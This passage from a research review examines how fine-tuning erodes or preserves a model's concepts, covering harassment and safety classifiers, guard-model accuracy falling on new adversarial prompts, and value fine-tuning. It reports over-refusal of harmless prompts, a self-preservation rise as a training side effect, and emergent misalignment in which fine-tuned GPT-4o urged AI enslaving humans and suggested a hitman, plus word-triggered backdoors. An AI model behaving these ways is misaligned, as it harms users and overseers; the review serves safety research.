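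In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning can keep this divergence low without a penalty. In this method, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained some versions of a small Qwen model this way and others on written solutions (supervised fine-tuning), with tasks in mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Both groups could reach similar scores on the new tasks, but the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the supervised ones lost a good deal.

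To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that indicated whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. The KL divergence on this new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task of recognizing clothes. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and measures of feature change for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

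Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the team chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing answers. Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens the ones the model already tends to give, while training on written solutions can pull it toward ones it would rarely have given.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so they attribute the advantage to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model wasn't enough, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting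 substantially.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is less certain. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two larger language models. Greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on the other, though each combination of model and task had only six runs.

Reinforcement learning may have little advantage for a classifier that answers with a single "yes" or "no". In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyze a linear classifier that can word each answer in several ways, such as "4" or "four". Supervised training teaches it the teacher's preferred wording as well as the correct answer. They prove that learning this wording can cause errors on an earlier task even if every training answer is correct, while reinforcement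 learning from the same starting point causes none. This source of forgetting disappears if each category has only one wording.

Their analysis also shows a drawback of reinforcement learning, which is that it is slowest where the moderators' definition differs most from the model's own. For the same weights and message, supervised training and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction, toward the correct category, but reinforcement learning multiplies the push by the probability that the model already gives that category. If the starting model gives the moderators' label a probability of 2%, the push is a fiftieth as strong as in supervised training.

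### Replaying general data

Replay mixes general examples, often pretraining text, into the fine-tuning data. If a share *ρ* of the training is on general text, the loss becomes

loss = (1 − *ρ*) × loss on the new task + *ρ* × loss on general text.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes the second term as a penalty that reduces both forgetting and overfitting to a small dataset. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports much less forgetting with replay. Replay can even improve performance on the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Kotha and Liang's finding that replay made target data up to 2.06 times as effective, though in training before the usual fine-tuning stage.

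Replay can also save time. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models learned English and then Spanish. A low learning rate reduced forgetting of English but slowed their learning of Spanish. Replay in the form of a KL penalty allowed a high learning rate without the forgetting it usually causes.

The choice of general data matters, however. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data with training on a broad collection of instructions. The broad collection led to slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning but made the models less sensitive to prompt wording. New general data can evidently cause changes of its own. The instruction training that reduced sticking avoided some of this by using responses written by the starting model.

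A forum usually can't get its model's pretraining data, and ordinary web text might do little to preserve the model's judgment about veiled threats. A closer substitute would be a varied set of unlabeled messages, with the starting model's probabilities as the targets. The loss on those targets differs from the KL penalty only by a constant.

### When the starting model is wrong

All of these methods preserve the starting model's mistakes along with its knowledge. The joking insult shows the conflict exactly. Suppose the labels mark such messages as harmless, the starting model gives them a probability *p* of being harassment, and a KL penalty covers the same messages. The total loss is lowest when the new probability is

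*q* = *βp*/(1 + *β*).

With *p* = 73%, a penalty weight of *β* = 1 brings *q* down to 37%, and the classifier stops flagging the jokes. With *β* = 3, *q* is 55% and the jokes stay flagged. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the label loss and the penalty are both averages, so adding labels wouldn't change the balance between them.

The forum could partly avoid the conflict by including its rule about friends in the starting model's prompt when calculating the penalty. The fine-tuned model would then stay close to a model that has the right definition in its prompt. This can't work if the starting model can't do the task, as with the small models that Alderete and colleagues trained. On adversarial prompts, their LoRA encoder scored 64% and their fully fine-tuned one scored 70%, at learning rates taken from earlier work.

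A fine-tuned model can also stay close to the starting model on the training messages without staying close elsewhere. It could match the starting model's probabilities on ordinary messages and open insults but answer differently on veiled threats, which hardly affect the average difference between the two models.

### Choosing the strength without unfamiliar labels

A held-out set of familiar messages can't show which setting works best on unfamiliar ones. In one of Wortsman and colleagues' comparisons, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on unfamiliar images differed by as much as 8 points. The held-out set can still show how much accuracy on familiar messages is lost by keeping the model close to its starting point. A reasonable rule is to choose the setting that keeps the model closest to that point without a clear loss of accuracy on familiar data.

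In Alderete and colleagues' search over learning rates, their LoRA encoder scored between 86.3% and 86.9% on validation data at rates from one eighth to one half of the conventional one. A developer could therefore use the lowest of these rates with almost no loss of accuracy. At five times the conventional rate, accuracy fell to 68%.

For averaging, Wortsman and colleagues recommend *α* = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. Trying other values requires no retraining, so the forum can lower *α* until the score on familiar messages begins to fall. It can raise *λ* or *β* in the same way, but each value takes another training run. With LoRA, it makes sense to settle the learning rate before trying smaller ranks. For replay, the forum can increase *ρ* until fine-tuning no longer raises the loss on held-out general text, which can be measured without human labels.

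With only 200 labels, small losses in accuracy are hard to detect. Even if the forum tests on all of them through cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the set and testing on the rest, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

The forum can also run both models on a few thousand unlabeled messages from the new setting, office chat, and calculate the KL divergence between their answers. A high value is a warning, but it could result from either a correction or damage, so a moderator still has to read some of the messages on which the two models disagree.

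## What this means for safety classifiers

Companies that run AI chatbots face the forum's problem on a much larger scale. Many of them use a guard model, a separate classifier that labels each prompt or response as safe or unsafe. New kinds of misuse keep appearing, and some of the most serious are rare, so guard models often have to classify the kinds of cases where fine-tuned models are least reliable.

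### Where to put the policy

A developer can train a safety classifier on examples labeled under a fixed list of harms, such as violence, fraud and self-harm. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the classifier is not given the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and it may learn something like the violent-word rule instead. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they need thousands of labeled examples, and developers have to retrain them whenever the policy changes.

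Alternatively, the developer can put the written policy in a general model's prompt, alongside the message to classify, and change the policy by editing the text. Because the weights don't change, the model can't lose any of its grasp of the concept, but it also can't learn conventions that the policy leaves out. A large model that reasons before answering costs far more per message.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on many different policies, each stated in the prompt, and then prompt it with whichever policy applies. If the training data include the same message with different labels under different policies, the model can't fit the data by ignoring the prompt. This should help prevent the sticking that Martin and Roger observed.

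OpenAI recommends giving the policy to a reasoning model when a harm is new or changing, the domain is subtle, developers have few examples, or quality matters more than speed. A forum with 200 labels meets most of these conditions.

OpenAI uses both kinds of classifier for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then checks it against a detailed policy. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power. The fast classifier limits what such a system can catch. If it passes on only 40% of veiled threats, the system misses the other 60%, however accurate the reasoning model is. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, and developers should measure its recall separately for each subtle category.

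### A steep fall on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91%, but scored only 34% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but scored only 56% on the public prompts.

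Part of this difference comes from the share of harmless prompts in each set, not from unfamiliar content. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that labeled everything safe would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, so we can estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set. The ranges in the table cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

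| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% → 34% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87% → 41% | 83–85% → 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57% → 30% | 32–34% → 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% → 25% | 21–22% → 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56% → 50% | 49–51% → 46–53% |

Llama Guard lost 26 points of accuracy but caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard really did perform worse on the new prompts, and both missed most of the harmful ones.

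Even so, these results don't prove that fine-tuning eroded anything, mainly because Young didn't test the guards' prompted starting models. The 57-point fall is a generalization gap that may involve no erosion. Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts or similar ones, which would have inflated the first score and exaggerated the fall. The new prompts may also be harder for any model, since Young designed them to be difficult. There are few of them, but the margin of error of about eight points is far too small to explain the fall. Some categories have only ten prompts, so their separate scores are unreliable.

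Another study, *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), comes close to supplying that baseline. It tested Qwen3Guard-8B alongside Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same family and size, on four other public datasets. The guard did slightly better on three. On the fourth, a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the guard scored 73% and the general model 85%. A different definition of "unsafe" could explain that gap, and none of the four results resembles a collapse.

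Young also found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven prompt templates, and took this as a sign that the guard had learned general safety concepts. But a guard that ignored the template would be just as stable, and Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy on new prompts is evidence against Young's interpretation.

### Image guards under new policies

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared image guards with general models on eight categories missing from SafeVision's training labels, including guns, cocaine, gambling and cults. Every model received a written policy and four examples described in words. Two specialized guards, LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3, did much worse than the general models GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-26B. The team's own guard, SafeVision-8B, did about as well as the general models.

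Xu and colleagues credit their training data, which had six different questions and answers for each image. They argue that a model trained with only one per image quickly loses its ability to understand images and follow policies. Even with the added variety, the smaller SafeVision-2B tended to fall back on its trained categories when the prompt defined new ones.

The specialized guards may well have lost some ability during fine-tuning, but the comparison can't show it, because neither general model is the one they were fine-tuned from. Some of the new categories were also new mainly in name. SafeVision's training labels already included weapons and substance abuse, which presumably covered many pictures of guns and cocaine.

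In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 62 unsafe images and used an image editor to remove only the offending part of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labeled all the images under five policies. Level 1 allows everything, levels 3 and 4 are close to common social norms, and level 5 forbids even a kiss.

The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They used supervised fine-tuning for some versions and reinforcement learning for others. The table gives accuracy for level 1, where no image is unsafe, and F1 for the other levels.

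| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted starting model) | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Supervised, level 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, level 1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Supervised, level 4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Reinforcement, level 4 | 43 | 19 | 39 | 75 | 74 |
| Supervised, level 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement, level 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

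Supervised training at level 1 made the classifier useless. Every training label was "safe", so the model learned to always answer "safe", and it kept doing so under the other four policies. This is an extreme case, because no company would train a guard without any unsafe examples. Supervised training at level 4 is more realistic, and it lowered the model's score by 12 points at level 5 and 6 points at level 2 but raised it at the other three levels.

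Reinforcement learning never lowered any score by more than about five points, but it often taught the model less, too. At level 5, it raised the score on the trained policy by under 3 points, compared with 14 for supervised training. Only at level 4 did it raise that score slightly more than supervised training did, while lowering scores elsewhere by less. With so few images, though, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

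Piao and colleagues also compared supervised and reinforcement training on LLaVAGuard's training set. On that dataset's own test, the supervised guard scored 85, the reinforcement-trained guard 72 and the starting model 57. Across the five policies the order was reversed, with the starting model at 49, the reinforcement-trained guard at 46 and the supervised guard at 33. The supervised guard also lost general skills, and wrote a safety report when asked a multiple-choice question about cars in a picture.

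Reinforcement learning prevented most of the erosion. The version that slightly outscored the starting model, 49.4 to 48.7, was trained on pairs of original and edited images. The images in each pair differ in little besides what the policy forbids, so the model has fewer shortcuts to learn. But the team made the test images in the same way, which may have helped its score.

### Training on many policies

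Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on varied policies prevents this kind of loss. Their training data came from 19 lists of harms with 167 categories in total. Each prompt contained a random selection of categories from one list, always including the correct one, and the model had to give a verdict and name the category. For comparison, they trained the same starting models on the same data with one fixed list in the prompt.

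The four test datasets used lists of harms absent from the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the safe-or-unsafe verdict and then for the category.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted starting model) | 92.7 / 76.5 | 86.9 / 54.5 |
| Fixed list, rewards for verdicts | 91.8 / 18.5 | 91.6 / 25.2 |
| Varied lists, rewards for verdicts | 93.0 / 72.2 | 92.8 / 74.1 |
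| Varied lists, worked examples, rewards for verdicts and categories | 93.1 / 79.9 | 92.8 / 79.7 |

Training with a fixed list of harms lowered Qwen3's category accuracy by 58 points, while its verdicts got only one point worse. Category accuracy also fell from 72% to 22% on datasets that had contributed to the training data, so unfamiliar policies can't be the main reason. The model may have stopped naming categories properly because the fixed-list training didn't reward it. The varied prompts listed different harms each time and also asked for the category, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from variety.

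In the full version, both fine-tuned models scored higher on average than their prompted starting models. Fine-tuning also reduced the compute needed to run the guard by cutting Qwen3's average answer on familiar datasets from 371 words to 78. But average gains can hide losses on individual datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the fully trained Qwen3 scored two points below its starting model on verdicts and three points below on categories.

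OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models follow the same general design. OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, to reason from whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with their own starting models:

| Test | 120b, before → after | 20b, before → after |
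|---|---|---|
| Correct under several policies at once (accuracy) | 32.5 → 46.3 | 32.1 → 43.6 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | 80.4 → 82.9 | 78.7 → 82.9 |
| ToxicChat, messages to a chatbot (F1) | 76.7 → 79.3 | 75.9 → 79.9 |

The models improved on every test. The gain in the first row looks large partly because an answer counts only if the label is right under every policy in the prompt. If there were ten policies and errors were independent across them, 32.5% would correspond to 89.4% accuracy on each policy and 46.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI used its own policies for these tests, and they may resemble those in the training data, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models would handle a policy that a forum writes for itself.

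The training also had side effects. OpenAI tested whether the models followed a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. The smaller model got worse on all six tests and the larger one on four. These tests concern chat, a use OpenAI doesn't recommend for these models.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but publishes no figures for them. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, provide some. The table gives accuracy in percent:

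| Test | gpt-oss-20b, prompted | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight safety test sets | 83 | 82 | 86 | 77 |
| Responses that people labeled under one written policy | 73.4 | 91.9 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Vandalism in 100 Wikipedia edits | 86 | 90 | – | – |

WildGuard, which has a fixed list of harms, came out ahead on the eight test sets, one of which shares a source with its training data. On the hand-labeled responses, gpt-oss-safeguard did best of the four. Suleymanov and colleagues had expected this because its prompt closely matched the policy the annotators used. The starting model had a general-purpose judging prompt, so the 18-point gap between the two may come largely from their prompts. The difference on Wikipedia is four edits.

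Better prompting also closed most of these gaps without training. In the team's own system, copies of gpt-oss-20b argue for and against a verdict using passages from the policy, and another copy decides. With this setup, the model scored between 91% and 92% on the hand-labeled responses and 90% on the Wikipedia edits. The system calls the model several times for each message, so fine-tuning may still reach the same accuracy with less computation.

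### Guards that held up, and guards that didn't

Some safety classifiers with a fixed definition of harm generalize reasonably well. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained small encoders of up to 304 million weights to label a prompt and mark the words that made it unsafe. They report that the classifier remained robust on risk categories missing from its training data.

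The largest version of the classifier reached an F1 of 88 on AEGIS2.0, the dataset it was trained on, but 79 on WildGuardMix and 70 on ToxicChat. Annotators' definitions differ between these datasets, so the gap reflects both new content and new labeling rules. Encoders this small can do little from a prompt alone, so fine-tuning has little of that ability to erode. They may be a sensible choice for a developer who needs a fast guard and already has good labels. Fine-tuning can also help on unfamiliar data, as it did with implicit hate speech.

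Another way to deal with the shortage of examples is to train on large synthetic datasets written from a policy, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. A developer can generate as many examples of a rare harm as the training needs, and a new dataset when the policy changes. The forum could do the same with veiled threats. But the guard still learns only the cases that the policy's writers anticipated or the model generated, and it still has to be retrained when the policy changes.

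Retraining a safety classifier can itself damage it, even when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three classifiers on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers, which damaged all three. One of them, Granite Guardian, rejected 85% of a set of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none afterwards.

The test used only 20 harmful prompts and scored answers by searching for keywords. After the training, none of Granite Guardian's answers counted as either rejecting or helping with a request. Ordinary instruction data teach a model to write answers rather than verdicts, so part of the apparent collapse could be a change of format. But Granite Guardian's internal features also stopped separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, which suggests that more than the format changed. Although WildGuard's rejection rate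 fell from 35% to 5%, its features separated the prompts as well as before, so it seems to have kept the distinction and stopped using it.

Hossain and colleagues largely prevented the damage to Granite Guardian by penalizing changes to the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With the penalty, the model still rejected 75% of the harmful prompts after training.

Retraining went much better in Pham, Vu and colleagues' *UniGuard* (2026). They trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B on 1,000 safety cases, most of which appeared in several forms, such as a single prompt, a long conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. Besides learning the labels, the model learned to give different forms of the same case similar features. On eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points and changed by about one point at most on any test.

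F1 rose from 10 to 66 on records of agents' actions. On two tests with policies supplied in the prompt, it rose from 4 to 65 and from 57 to 75. Even without the two extra training objectives, ordinary fine-tuning on the varied cases produced large gains on the first two of these three tests.

This is good evidence that retraining needn't damage a guard, but it is little evidence about how the guard handles unfamiliar harms. Six of the eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses come from the same four sources as the training cases. On the other two, F1 changed by −0.7 and +0.1. The starting model was already a guard, so the study can't show what it lost in its original safety training. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the guard is robust to entirely new kinds of harm. The contrast with the previous study is still instructive, because that study retrained guards on data with no safety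 labels, while Pham and colleagues kept the safety task in every example.

### Tests before deployment

A deployer can simulate a new harm by leaving one category out of the training data. A forum, for example, could train a copy of its classifier without any examples of doxxing, add doxxing to the written policy, and measure how many doxxing posts the copy catches. Repeating this for each category gives some idea of how the finished classifier would handle a harm nobody has thought of yet. The omitted category has to differ in substance from those that remain, so leaving out "guns" while keeping "weapons" tests very little.

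Each category also needs at least several dozen test cases, because recall is so noisy in small samples.

To find out whether a guard follows its policy, the deployer needs messages whose correct label changes when the policy does. The forum could take 50 insults between friends and classify each one twice, under a policy that forbids them and under one that allows them. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it is right once per message and scores 50%. It is better to count only the messages classified correctly under both policies, because that guard then scores zero. Adding some open threats, which both policies forbid, catches a guard that changes its answer whenever the wording of the policy changes. The forum should also test a policy on a different subject, such as spoilers, if it might reuse the classifier.

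Evaluations should run the same tests on the fine-tuned guard and on its starting model, giving the starting model the same written policy and a prompt carefully refined on separate examples. Both models need thresholds that produce the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise a guard can appear better at detecting threats merely because it flags more messages. Evaluations should also report detection and false-alarm rates separately, because overall accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages, as it did for Llama Guard in Young's comparison.

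Because both models classify the same messages, the informative cases are those that only one of them gets right. Young compared guards in this way, using McNemar's test. If *b* is the number of messages that only the starting model gets right and *c* the number that only the guard gets right, the test calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose that out of 100 veiled threats, the starting model catches 18 that the fine-tuned classifier misses, and the classifier catches 6 that the starting model misses. McNemar's test statistic is then (18 − 6)²/(18 + 6) = 6. If the two models were equally good at catching veiled threats, a value above about 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A value of 6 is therefore fairly strong evidence of erosion on veiled threats, even if the classifier is better on everything else.

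In that case, the forum can run both models and send a message to a moderator when either one flags it. This would catch every threat that either model catches, but it could nearly double the false alarms.

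## What this means for fine-tuning that targets values

Developers also fine-tune chatbots to behave well, for example to tell the truth or refuse to help with crimes. Unlike a harassment classifier, which only has to recognize harassment, a chatbot with good values also has to avoid taking part in it.

Suppose the forum adds an assistant that helps members write posts. The moderators could ask it what a veiled threat is, ask whether the message about the lock on the back door is one, or tell it to write a similar message to a neighbor. These requests test whether the model knows the concept, uses it to judge cases, and acts on it. Fine-tuning can change one of these three things without changing the others, so worse behavior after training doesn't prove that the model's grasp of the value has weakened.

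In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models whether they agreed with hateful claims. The answers were fairly safe, even from a model with no safety examples in its fine-tuning data, but the same models would often write an argument for such a claim when told to. The form of the training data also mattered. Models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" followed harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."

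### Refusals triggered by wording

In their main experiment, Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, mostly refusals. Without the safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding only 100 safety examples made harmful responses less common, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Scores on general tests of ability hardly changed.

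But with 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" This is another example of the violent-word rule. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that looked dangerous. These models are more than three years old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. But according to Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, safety-trained models still often refuse harmless requests, and attempts to fix this often involve a trade-off.

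A newer experiment measures the damage against the starting model. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They used LoRA to train it on about 40,000 manipulative requests, all paired with refusals:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests for political manipulation | 9% | 85% |
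| Gave unsafe responses to other harmful requests | 26% | 0.1% |
| Refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 2% | 74% |

A model that refuses three quarters of harmless prompts will naturally give few unsafe responses, so the second row is less of a success than it looks. The third row shows erosion in the model's actions, since the starting model answered nearly all of the harmless prompts. But the test counted only refusals, so the model may still have been able to say which prompts were harmless if asked.

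López-Ávila and colleagues also added about 5,000 harmless twins of the harmful requests, on the same subjects but with a different purpose. A KL penalty kept the model's responses to these twins close to the starting model's. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless twin fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful twin fell only from 92% to 88%.

The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In another comparison, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 15% to 5% when the team replaced general answers written by an outside model with Qwen's own. Martin and Roger had used self-written responses for a similar reason. These experiments covered one topic and mostly one model, with far more data than a forum would have. But they show that a model can't learn where to stop refusing from tens of thousands of examples if every example is a refusal.

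Safety behavior can also be uneven across groups, which resembles the neglect of rare categories. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a model that refuses a toxic request about Mexican people but answers the same request about French people. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues found that models protected some populations well but left underrepresented ones vulnerable to the same attacks. Such a gap doesn't necessarily mean that protection has eroded, because the model may never have protected those groups.

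### Bad behavior that spreads

Over-refusal happens when a model attaches a value to the wrong features of a request. In other experiments, narrow training has changed a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behavior. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans,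 and in one it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code didn't have the effect either when the user had asked for the flaws, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself.

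Misalignment rates depend heavily on the format of the question. The insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them as Python strings, a format close to its training data. Models trained on number sequences that often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were most misaligned when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. A developer who tests only plain questions could miss most of the misalignment.

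The training data doesn't have to be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, looked for similar effects in data that a business might plausibly use. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 questions and answers and then tested it on topics absent from the training data, including criminal justice, medicine and moral reasoning. A second model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the average change across topics:

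| Training examples | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 200 left-leaning answers about economics | +0.17 |
| 200 right-leaning answers about economics | −0.19 |
| 62 left-leaning answers about business and finance | +0.13 |
| 62 right-leaning answers about business and finance | −0.14 |
| 50 answers about workplace policy, with a focus on diversity | +0.15 |

The training answers were factually defensible, and the political sets didn't mention parties or politicians. But 50 answers about hiring and performance reviews moved the model's views on other subjects almost as far as 200 left-leaning answers about economics did. Accuracy on a mathematics test changed by at most one percentage point, so a check of general ability would have missed the shift in views.

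The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On OpinionsQA, an outside test of political opinions, the model's score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Google's Gemma 3 12B also shifted less than GPT-4.1, with changes of −0.04 and +0.09.

Graham and colleagues also trained a model on accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine. Its score for correcting users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. In this experiment, though, the scores on control questions moved too, by 0.27, so the training may have partly changed the model's general tone.

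The team then put five training examples in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1. On economics, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other topics, the shift was usually in the same direction but smaller, and the right-leaning examples often had little effect. Graham and colleagues suggest prompting as an easy way to preview what fine-tuning will do.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, give reason to doubt that putting examples in a prompt shows what fine-tuning on them would do. They trained three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time, from a set of 24, and measured the effect on the other traits. On the instruction-trained Qwen3.5-9B, the side effects of putting eight examples in the prompt had a correlation of only 0.16 with those of fine-tuning. Describing the trait in a system prompt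 predicted the side effects better, with a correlation of 0.58, and fine-tuning a different model predicted them best, at 0.71. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation for eight examples in the prompt was 0.67.

The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change, whether Hunter and colleagues used prompts, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Some were unwelcome. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 on a scale based on standard deviations. Training on deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and rules, raised self-preservation by 0.57. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once, so individual figures could be off, but both increases appeared in all three models.

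### Lost values or a different character

Emergent misalignment may leave the model's grasp of harm intact, even though it looks much worse than ordinary erosion. The model could still be able to distinguish harmful advice from harmless advice, but have become more likely to give harmful advice.

One explanation is the persona selection model, proposed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah in 2026. As Hunter and colleagues describe it, a language model learns many kinds of characters in pretraining, and later training changes how probable each one is as the assistant. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how small clues could add up. Suppose the probability of a malicious assistant starts at 1 in 10,000, and a malicious assistant is 0.2% more likely than a decent one to write each piece of insecure code. After 6,000 independent examples, the odds of a malicious assistant have grown by a factor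 of 1.002⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 160,000, which raises the probability to 94%. If the user asks for the flaws, a decent assistant would be just as likely to write them, so the examples don't change the probability.

This calculation simplifies real training. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions, and the format of the question shouldn't matter so much if the model had simply become malicious. But the calculation fits the control experiments, and it suggests why a few dozen examples could be enough if each were stronger evidence of a malicious assistant. With 200 examples, a malicious assistant would have to be about 6% more likely than a benign one to produce each example for the effect to be the same.

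Narrow data can cause over-refusal for a similar reason. A training set that contains only refused requests fits both a sensible assistant and one that refuses anything alarming. It has no examples on which the two would respond differently, so the model's behavior on other requests depends largely on what it learned before fine-tuning.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives direct evidence that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the checkpoint it starts from. Training on the same insecure code made some checkpoints from a model's pretraining more misaligned and others slightly safer.

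Several findings suggest that emergent misalignment mostly changes which behavior a model expresses:

- Betley and colleagues could train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. Since the same weights produced normal answers without the word, the training can't have destroyed whatever those answers depend on.
- The insecure-code models usually continued to refuse explicitly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests showed the opposite pattern, with less refusal but no comparable spread of bad behavior.
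- A base model, which had no safety training to lose, also gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code. It did so more often than the instruction-trained version when the questions appeared inside a program.
- Hunter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, which found that emergently misaligned models were aware of their misalignment.

The last finding is the most relevant to the question, because a model can't identify its own behavior as bad without some grasp of good behavior.

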